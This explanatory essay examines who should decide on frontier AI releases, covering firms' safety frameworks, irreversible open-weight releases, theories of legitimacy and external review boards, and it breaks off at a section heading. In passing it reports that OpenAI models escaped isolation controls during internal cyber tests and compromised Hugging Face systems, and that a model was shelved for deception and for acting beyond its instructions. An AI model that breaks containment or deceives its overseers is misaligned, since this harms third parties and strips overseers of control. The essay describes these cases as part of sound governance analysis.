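# Procedures that could give AI release decisions legitimacy beyond the releasing firm

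## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and which releases cannot be undone?

A release decision is the choice whether, when, to whom and in what form a developer makes an AI model available. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and most have used the amount of training computation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵. Only a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models.

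Frontier AI firms mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Californian and European law does require developers to document how they manage the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement, and under it the company deploys only models whose remaining risk it judges acceptable.

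### Four forms of release

For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so what a developer can take back depends largely on who controls the weights.

Internal use comes first, and outsiders seldom see it. Staff run the model on the firm's own machines, for instance to write code or help train its successor. The firm can switch the model off at once but cannot undo what it has already done, and the damage may reach outsiders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls that should have isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.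 Unreleased weights could also be stolen. OpenAI protects its own with encryption, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access, but a thief who got past all this would hold a copy that no one could recall.

Firms have begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

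The next form is access for selected partners, such as security researchers or a few business customers. Contracts and identity checks keep access within this group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for severe risks, counts "trust-based access" as a safeguard and lets the developer admit wider groups gradually while it watches for abuse. The developer can close a partner's account at any time, but the partner keeps whatever the model produced before then, such as a list of unknown software flaws.

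Most people use frontier models through the company's servers, by way of a chat application or an interface for programmers. Because the firm keeps the weights, it can monitor use, block accounts, tighten the model's refusals overnight or withdraw the model altogether. This control matters because no developer knows everything a model can do at release, and a firm that has kept the weights can respond to what is discovered later. OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people later find better tools and techniques for drawing them out.

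The releasing firm has much less control over outputs. A rival can send a model many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Withdrawing the original afterwards does not affect the imitation. The knowledge that a capability is possible spreads even more easily. A competitor that has seen a model do something no longer has to wonder whether trying to reproduce it would be worthwhile. A convincing announcement can have the same effect, even if nobody outside the firm has used the model.

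In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights so that anyone can copy and run it. The developer can later take down its own download page and decline to publish a successor, but it cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid some uses, but it does little against people who ignore it, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If a dangerous ability is discovered a year later, everyone with a copy already has it. OpenAI's testing accounts for some of these risks. Its testers should also try retraining any model whose weights it plans to publish, and publication can call for a new assessment of a model that the firm already offers on its servers.

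The permanence of open models is also part of their appeal, because a hospital or government that runs its own copy does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Lehane defends open models partly for reasons of sovereignty and control over data.

A release is irreversible if nobody can later withdraw its main effects, such as copied weights or spread knowledge. Releasing open weights is the clearest example. Server access is only partly reversible, since ending the service does not undo any training a rival has already done with it. A procedure has to get more right before an open-weight release, because courts, regulators and customers can help correct a bad decision about a service afterwards but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

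### How a firm decides

The leading firms have published similar safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists testing schedules, conditions for halting development, oversight arrangements and plans for updating the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how these elements work together. The version described here dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

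OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

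Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for deeper study, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a further report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it and how well they work. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

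That recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. The value of that power depends on timing, since a reversal after an open-weight release would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

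Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other firms' models pose anyway.

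The thresholds have had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The procedure slowed the company down, but OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run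 the tests, specified the safeguards and judged them good enough.

The people who test the model also work for the firm. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### A firm that stopped itself, and a firm that rewrote its rules

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Observers expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would handle without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI did so because the model showed high levels of deception and was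 willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is real evidence that internal procedures can work, because a firm in a fierce race gave up a flagship product on safety grounds, apparently without any outside body forcing it to. It is weaker evidence that the procedure would work next time. OpenAI's framework contains no numerical limit for deception. Staff may argue in a model's favour that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". Somebody in the company has to decide what is sufficient. A different leadership, or the same leadership under more commercial pressure, might have decided otherwise, and the public would again have had no say.

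A firm can change its own release rules, as Anthropic has done. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

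Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if one developer pauses to improve its protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

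The argument has force, and Anthropic did retain some conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic has promised no delay for the situation between these two, a close race in which at least one rival has weak protections, although that is when people outside the industry might most want one.

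*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger TheZvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some of them now regard safety promises from any AI firm as worthless. The critics are right that these promises last only as long as the firm wants them to, though calling them worthless seems too strong given what OpenAI did in September. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework and had reached version 3.4 by July, the fifth version in under five months. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall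 risk, that it admits the change publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival.

In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026, notes on version 3.1). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Within a year, the company had given up a duty to pause and then chosen to pause. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic made them itself and can end the pause in the same way.

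### The people outside the decision

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the people who build it are "willing (or required) to hold it back" at signs of trouble. In 2026, holding a model back is mostly voluntary, and the company that decides has a product to sell. Anthropic commits to explaining in its risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It makes that judgement on behalf of the whole world, though it thinks third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are good enough.

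A release affects competitors early. Once one firm releases a dangerous model with thin safeguards, the others have a reason to relax theirs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written that possibility into their policies. People in other countries are also exposed. Lehane accepts that failures "could have consequences far beyond the country in which they are developed". Someone in Nairobi or Jakarta whose bank is open to an attack that a model made possible cannot vote for the government that might regulate the model's developer. Later generations will inherit any release that cannot be withdrawn, including open weights from rival firms that follow no such policy. None of these people took part in the decision, and they cannot contest it or dismiss the executives who made it.

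## What would make a release decision legitimate?

A firm that publishes a model's weights makes a decision for people who never agreed to let it. Whether this wrongs them depends on what gives anyone the right to decide for others. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for governments, and later for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). Few considered companies releasing products, so their theories need some adapting.

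### The right to decide and the reputation for having it

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, and a firm can benefit from confusing them. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others, whether or not they believe it does. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that people who argue about whether the WTO is legitimate are disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

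Sociologists study whether people believe an authority is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on this belief, which he traced to long tradition, faith in a leader, and trust in legality. Mark Suchman's 1995 review of research on organisations likewise treats legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's conduct is proper. A frontier AI firm is too young to draw on tradition, but some people trust its founder and others trust it because it obeys the law. Surveys and experiments can measure this trust but cannot show whether the firm deserves it, and good publicity may increase trust without any change in how the firm makes decisions.

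The political theorist David Beetham connects the two meanings by arguing that a power relationship is legitimate if "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. A procedure fails this test if people approve of it only because they misunderstand how it works.

A. John Simmons argues that showing that having a state is better than having none justifies states in general, but does not give a particular state the right to command a particular person. For Simmons, that right requires the person's actual consent. Defenders of AI firms tend to conflate these two kinds of justification. If the world is safer with careful firms at the frontier than with only careless ones, that is a good reason for careful firms to exist, but it does not follow that one of them may choose which risks a farmer in Kenya should run.

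Firms can't easily show that the people at risk from a release have consented to it. Customers accept terms of service, but most of the people at risk are not customers, and their silence may not count as consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, Simmons counts silence as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and the consequences of objecting are not too severe. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer adds that whoever makes the proposal must have standing to make it. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the board has agreed, but if a window washer swings in and proposes the same meeting, silence means nothing. A firm that posts its release plan, hears few complaints and goes ahead seems to be in much the same position as the window washer. David Hume objected to tacit consent by comparing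 a citizen who stays in his country to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into the sea. His objection also applies to model releases, because people cannot leave the world in which a model has been released.

### Does a lawful business need permission?

A firm can reply that it commands nobody and sells a lawful product, and that lawful businesses do not ask the world's permission before a launch. When a supermarket opens and the grocer next door goes bankrupt, the grocer has lost a great deal but had no right to a vote on the opening.

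The reply is correct for most software and most AI models, but the freedom to sell without asking depends on two conditions. Buyers choose most of the risks for themselves, and if the product injures someone else, a court can order compensation and a regulator can order a recall. Neither condition holds for an open-weight release that endangers large numbers of people who never used the model. Few firms could pay for harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework defines as severe, and no regulator can recall the copies.

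Legislators already require advance permission for some dangerous goods. Medical device makers are lawful businesses, yet they need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2025. The agency can also order recalls and withdraw its authorisation, and device makers do not usually see this as hostile to business.

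When no law forbids a release, the firm breaks no rule by going ahead, but that also does not settle who should make the rule. Philosophers distinguish a liberty to act from a power to impose duties on others. The firm has the legal liberty to release, but outsiders have no duty to put up with the results, and their legislature may later take that liberty away.

The idea of non-domination helps answer the remaining objection, that a firm does not rule anyone and most theories of legitimacy concern the right to rule. Rost takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A firm whose release could help criminals shut down hospitals abroad has this capacity, even if it commands no one and behaves well. The demand for more than legality therefore applies to a small class of releases,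 those whose gravest effects fall on outsiders and are hard to repair.

### Participation, process and results

For that class, something has to supply the missing right. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to divide the arguments for democratic authority into two kinds. Government "by the people" gives input legitimacy, which means that binding decisions should come from the real preferences of the people they bind. Government "for the people" gives output legitimacy, which means that decisions should serve those people's common interest and solve problems they could not solve separately.

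AI firms rely heavily on output to justify their release decisions. They say that they are careful and that their models will speed up medicine. Even if both claims are true, they satisfy only half of Scharpf's definition of output legitimacy, which also requires institutions that stop the powerful from abusing their position, such as individual rights, independent courts and leaders whom voters can remove. Good results that depend on a chief executive's good character do not meet this requirement.

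On the input side, a firm has customers and shareholders but no electorate. A national parliament has an electorate, but it often leaves out people affected by the parliament's decisions. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised the policy. A Californian statute on AI could likewise affect people in Jakarta who had no say in it. Enlarging the electorate to the whole world would create another problem, because Scharpf thinks a minority can reasonably accept majority rule only if it shares a sense of common identity with the majority and trusts it to care about the minority's welfare. Requiring everyone's agreement avoids that problem, since people who have consented cannot complain of injury, but it gives each person a veto and would probably prevent any decision.

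In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt calls the quality of the process between input and output "throughput" legitimacy, and judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. More participation can partly make up for mediocre policy, and good policy can partly make up for limited participation. But Schmidt argues that a better process will not persuade people to overlook bad results or the lack of a say, while a corrupt, biased or incompetent process discredits even a good decision.

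Schmidt writes about the European Union, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for AI firms, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Immaculate testing records do not give a firm anyone's authorisation. If employees catch the firm ignoring its own tests, however, that damages trust in the release, even if the release was safe.

### When knowing more gives a right to decide

Developers know their models better than almost anyone else does. Their expertise gives outsiders a reason to believe a developer's estimate of a risk, but it does not entitle the developer to accept that risk for them. Similarly, a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that a patient is ill, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation.

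The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how expertise can give someone a right to direct others. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one person's will to another's could be justified, and answers that authority has to be a service. Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a family that cannot test its water for lead does better to follow the water inspector's instruction. That instruction then replaces the family's own weighing of the evidence, rather than being one more consideration to weigh.

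A firm already has reason not to cause disasters. On Raz's argument, an outside board would therefore have authority over the firm's releases if the firm avoided disasters more reliably by obeying the board than by trusting its own judgment. The board might do better even if it knew less than the firm's engineers, because it isn't under pressure to meet a quarterly revenue target or launch before a rival. But it would have to understand the tests. A board that misread them would do worse than the firm, and Raz's argument would then favour leaving the decision to the firm.

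Raz also accepted that on some matters it is better for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and the risks a society takes with its own future may well be one of them. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A secret committee that always judged risks correctly might satisfy the thesis even though no citizen had chosen it, heard from it or been able to argue with it.

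### A standard for bodies without an electorate

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, which affect people everywhere but answer to no world electorate. The legitimacy of these institutions is therefore a closer parallel to the AI case than the legitimacy of states. They reject three simple solutions. Requiring the consent of all states would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states matters, but poor democracies are seldom in a position to refuse, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy is not feasible because no worldwide public yet exists to take part in it.

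Their own "complex standard" keeps the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative could deliver much better. It must also have integrity, which it loses if its conduct departs flagrantly and repeatedly from its professed goals and procedures. They cite the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, where more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks and the oversight bodies did not follow the UN's own rules.

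Under the comparison of benefits, a firm cannot justify making the decision itself by showing only that its internal review is better than none, if a competent regulator could do much better. A slow regulator without technical staff also cannot claim the right to decide merely because it is public. On integrity, Anthropic openly abandoned its promise to pause, but this does not amount to a flagrant pattern. A firm that rewrote each rule whenever the rule began to constrain it would show such a pattern.

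The last element is that outsiders must be able to find out what the institution does, hear public justifications for its more important decisions, and dispute the terms of its accountability. Accountability alone is not enough. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An AI company may be just as accountable to its investors.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply similar thinking to AI firms in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that outsiders need ways to challenge a firm's view of the public interest because people disagree about what it requires. They identify three conditions that make such challenges possible: people can organise, different bodies hold different powers, and information comes from sources the firm does not control.

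Most outsiders will never be able to judge whether a frontier model is safe, but they can notice when a firm refuses to let others examine it. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer can reasonably assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. They also warn against setting the standard for legitimacy too high. An institution may be legitimate without being fully just, since people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all accept.

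### Everyone whom the decision affects

None of this settles who should have a say in a release decision. The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law and illustrates it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms. Nobody outside the United States has a lawful way to influence the billionaire, and one country sends soldiers. An irreversible release by a single firm has much the same structure. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are at the mercy of forces they cannot control.

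In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the principle includes everyone whom any available option might affect. For many decisions that means nearly everyone alive, voting through representatives. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who takes part, so nobody can choose the participants by waiting to see who is affected. For example, a model may have slight effects on Indonesia if the firm keeps it on its servers, but large ones if the firm publishes the weights. Excluding Indonesians because the firm will probably keep the model on its servers would prejudge the decision.

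*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), however, defends the narrower version, limited to people whom the decision actually affects, against the charge of incoherence. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that only Goodin's broad reading is coherent, but concludes that this reading cannot set the boundaries of a group that decides together, which is what people wanted the principle to do.

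A more basic doubt is whether being affected by a decision gives anyone a say in it. *Thesis Proposal Review*, a philosophy seminar at the Australian National University, gives the example of Sherlock, who bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's marriage proposal. Mary's answer will affect Sherlock, but he has no right to influence it. A grocer who loses customers to a supermarket is in a similar position. The obvious fix is to count only important interests, such as life, health and basic security, which a pandemic involves but a bet does not. Another proposal is to let groups run their own affairs as long as they do not injure outsiders, and to give outsiders a vote only if the injury is unavoidable. A developer could meet that condition by containing its model well enough that outsiders bear no serious risk. If it cannot, outsiders again have a claim to a say in the release.

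The principle has two limits. Goodin's version covers governments, although Fung and Gray report that most of the other contributors to their volume extend it to companies and other private bodies. Goodin also explains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the principle only identifies who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. It does not show that a model release should be put to a vote.

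Besides voting, Fung and Gray count the right to speak at a hearing as a say, along with a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on people who are absent. Under the most modest version of the principle, a decision probably needs explaining if it threatens the vital interests of someone who has no influence over it. This version seems the most defensible for AI releases because it does not require a world parliament and still covers the bank customer in Nairobi. People not yet born cannot use any of these channels themselves, so someone else would have to speak for them.

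### When nobody can reopen the decision

All the theories so far apply to ordinary decisions too. Permanence adds something. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, describes the function of legitimacy as securing voluntary compliance with decisions that people dislike. People who lose an election or a planning dispute comply for several reasons, among them habit, fear of penalties and respect for a fair hearing. They also know that they can try again. An argument about irreversible releases starts from there:

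1. People who lose a collective decision have reason to accept it partly because they can later reopen it.
2. After an irreversible release, nobody can reopen the decision in a way that withdraws its main effects.
3. When one of the usual reasons for acceptance is missing, the others have to be stronger if the decision is to be justified to the losers.
4. So an irreversible release needs a stronger justification than an ordinary choice.

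The first premise is the most doubtful. As a psychological claim, it may be false for permanent minorities, who comply without much hope of ever winning. It is more plausible as a moral claim, because the chance to reopen a decision lets people correct mistakes and means the losers' objections still count. Cohen and Suzor add a reason specific to AI, which is that any view of what serves the public will need revising because general-purpose models acquire new uses and side effects after launch. Governments also make permanent decisions, such as flooding a valley for a dam, but voters can remove the government afterwards and the displaced villagers can claim compensation. People harmed by a foreign firm's open weights can usually do neither.

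The second premise is true to varying degrees. Copies of a model stay in circulation, but software makers can fix the flaws it finds and health agencies can prepare for the diseases it might help someone spread. The better these defences, the weaker the argument. The severity of the possible harm also matters. Publishing a novel is irreversible too, yet nobody wants a licensing board for novels. Releasing a small translation model with open weights needs hardly more justification than publishing a novel.

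The conclusion also allows for release. A stronger justification might be better evidence, wider agreement among the people at risk, or a long trial on the firm's own servers before release.

The most serious objection is that withholding a model also imposes a decision on people. Suppose a disease kills 120,000 people a year and a model would let researchers find a treatment. If a three-month delay in release delays the treatment by three months, 30,000 people die waiting. Their deaths are as permanent as any harm an open release could cause, and they did not consent to the delay, just as others would not have consented to the release.

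This shows that withholding the model also needs a justification, one that somebody could give to the patients. Either choice may do permanent harm, but people who withhold the model for three months can still release it after looking at new evidence, whereas they cannot withhold it once it is released. The value of keeping that option depends on what anyone learns in the meantime. The delay may be justified, despite the 30,000 deaths, if testers use the three months to find out whether the model can help build a weapon, but not if nobody studies it.

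A firm can often provide access to a model without releasing its weights. The medical researchers could use the model through the firm's servers, and if their work goes as well there, patients lose nothing from the weights staying private. This will not satisfy a hospital that cannot depend on a foreign company's service. A rival may also release an equivalent model, in which case the first firm's restraint will only have delayed the release of such a model. That is more a reason for procedures to cover several firms than a reason to have none.

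A related objection is that the argument favours the status quo. Nobody voted for the present distribution of illness and poverty, so it is unclear why a higher bar should protect it. The objection is partly right, but the argument sets the higher bar for choices that people cannot reopen, whether or not those choices change the status quo. A treaty that permanently banned a technology, with no means of amendment, would need the stronger justification, as would destroying the only copy of a valuable model. Opening a service on a firm's own servers mostly would not, though it changes a great deal.

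Some bias toward delay remains in practice, because most irreversible acts are changes and because a "temporary" delay that officials renew every year is effectively a ban. The fairest remedy is probably to require whoever wants more delay to give new reasons each time, and to weigh the harm of waiting in the decision.

### Seven questions for any procedure

None of these theories was designed for AI releases, and no single one addresses every relevant issue. Together they suggest seven questions to ask a review board, a regulator or any other body that might take a release decision away from a single firm. The list is original to this reference, and someone else could reasonably divide the same material differently.

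| Short name | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can the body stop or delay a release? | The difference between expert advice and a right to decide; after an irreversible release, a verdict comes too late |
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss it? | The separation of powers in Cohen and Suzor; the World Bank's accountability to its donors |
| Mandate | Who authorised it? | Simmons on consent; input legitimacy in Scharpf |
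| Knowledge | Does it know enough? | The comparison of judgement in Raz; output legitimacy |
| Public reasons | Does it give reasons that outsiders can read? | Public justification in Buchanan and Keohane; throughput in Schmidt |
| Openness to challenge | Can those affected challenge it? | Contestation in Cohen and Suzor; the argument from irreversibility |
| Reach | Whose interests does it cover? | The all-affected principle; the mismatch between voters and the people a policy affects |

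Buchanan and Keohane treat their tests of substance as considerations that strengthen an institution's claim to legitimacy the more fully it meets them. That seems right here too, but the answers cannot be added up into a score, because how much the other qualities matter depends on whether the body has power. A body without power may be an excellent adviser, but the firm still decides and does not gain legitimacy from the adviser's merits. Flaws in a body's mandate or reasons are more serious when it has power, because it can then impose its mistakes on others.

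Rost has a comparable test, which overlaps considerably with the seven questions. It has six parts: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt the system), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether decisions sit at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience. Rost treats the overseer's ability to evaluate the system independently as a precondition of all six, whereas the seven questions list knowledge as a separate item. The seven questions leave out resilience and subsidiarity, which concern how well a whole system of government works more than who may make a particular decision.

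Rost applied the test to six arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. The arrangements showed strain on legitimacy and non-domination more consistently than on corrigibility and resilience. The same person devised the test and gave all the ratings, so this is weak evidence, but it fits a reasonable suspicion that building an off switch is easier than giving the public a say in when to use it.

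### A respected panel that advises in secret

Suppose a firm plans to publish the weights of a powerful biology model, and appoints and pays a panel of seven to review the plan. Two members have Nobel Prizes in medicine, one is a former supreme court judge, and all have spotless reputations. They read every test result, meet in private and send the chief executive a confidential letter. The firm then announces that a distinguished panel has reviewed the release.

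The panel does very well on knowledge and moderately well on independence. Its members have careers elsewhere and could resign without much hardship, but the firm chose them and need not reappoint them. The panel's only mandate comes from the firm, and it has no power to stop or delay anything. It gives the public no reasons. Outsiders cannot read its letter or tell whether it recommended release, so they cannot challenge the advice. The former judge may worry a good deal about people in other countries, but nothing obliges the panel to consider them.

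The announcement may still reassure people, which would give the release perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. Many who approve will assume that seven eminent people could have stopped the release. Their approval counts for little on Beetham's test because it would probably vanish if they learned that the panel had no such power. The panel may also have made the release safer, since a blunt letter from a Nobel laureate can change a chief executive's mind, but this would not give the firm any more right to decide.

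Publishing the letter would be an easy improvement. Buchanan and Keohane defend a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can override, so the panel could leave out anything that would help someone make a weapon and still publish its votes and reasoning. A chief executive who went against the advice would then have to do so in public, and other scientists could say where they thought the panel had gone wrong.

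The firm might instead keep the meetings secret and give the panel a veto. This would be an improvement, because the firm would no longer decide alone. But seven people chosen only by the firm would secretly control whether millions of others got a useful technology or a dangerous one. Buchanan and Keohane warn that "there can be no democratic response to secret action" by officials who do not answer to the public. The patients waiting for a treatment would not know whom to petition or what argument to answer.

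## Can a review board bind the firm that set it up?

A firm loses little by appointing a distinguished panel that it is free to ignore. Some companies have gone further and given a review board, a standing body outside the firm's management, a real say over products or releases. But the firm can often withdraw that say. A board binds the firm only if someone else can enforce the arrangement, and the boards that companies have created so far differ in who, if anyone, could do that.

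### Choices in designing a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board. Legal form probably matters most. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information easily because they know whom to ask. But management can disband the board at will and make life hard for members who object. An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, that has a contract with the company. The contract can make the board's decisions legally binding, which is very difficult to arrange inside a single company.

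Schuett and colleagues point out that even a board whose decisions are legally binding cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability for breach of contract. That may be enough for a service that the firm can still withdraw, but not for an open-weight release, which it cannot withdraw. A court might order the firm to wait, but only if the board learned of the plan in time and was willing to sue its own funder.

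The company's directors can choose the board's first members or leave the task to a formation committee. The board can then fill later vacancies itself, which makes it more independent. Members are better protected if the company cannot remove them over what they decide.

Pay and working hours limit what board members can learn. Axon, which makes Tasers for the police, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board held two official meetings a year. A board on that schedule could comment on a company's general direction but could hardly examine the test results for each new model. External boards also take longer than insiders to get information.

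Voting rules can matter just as much. Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board blocks the release if the firm needs its approval, but lets the release through if the firm may go ahead unless the board objects. For open weights, requiring approval is much safer, though it lets a minority of members block the release of a useful model.

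### Boards that could only protest

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Google's employees petitioned for the removal of a controversial appointee, one member resigned publicly on Twitter, and Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it. The employees had no formal role in the matter, but their pressure helped end the council. The council had no power to stop a release, and it closed before reviewing one.

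Axon's board lasted three years. In June 2022 nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Axon halted the project within days. The resignations seem to have achieved something, but members can resign only once, and theirs effectively ended the board. The threat of resignation also works only while the company can still reverse its decision. If members learn of an open-weight release from the announcement, their resignations will embarrass the firm but come too late to protect anyone.

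The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI had more formal power. The two companies set it up to approve the deployment of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first disputed this and then acknowledged it. There is no public record of the board refusing a release. Its members came from the two companies that stood to gain from the models, and nobody outside those companies could complain when one of them skipped the review.

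### A committee that can halt a release

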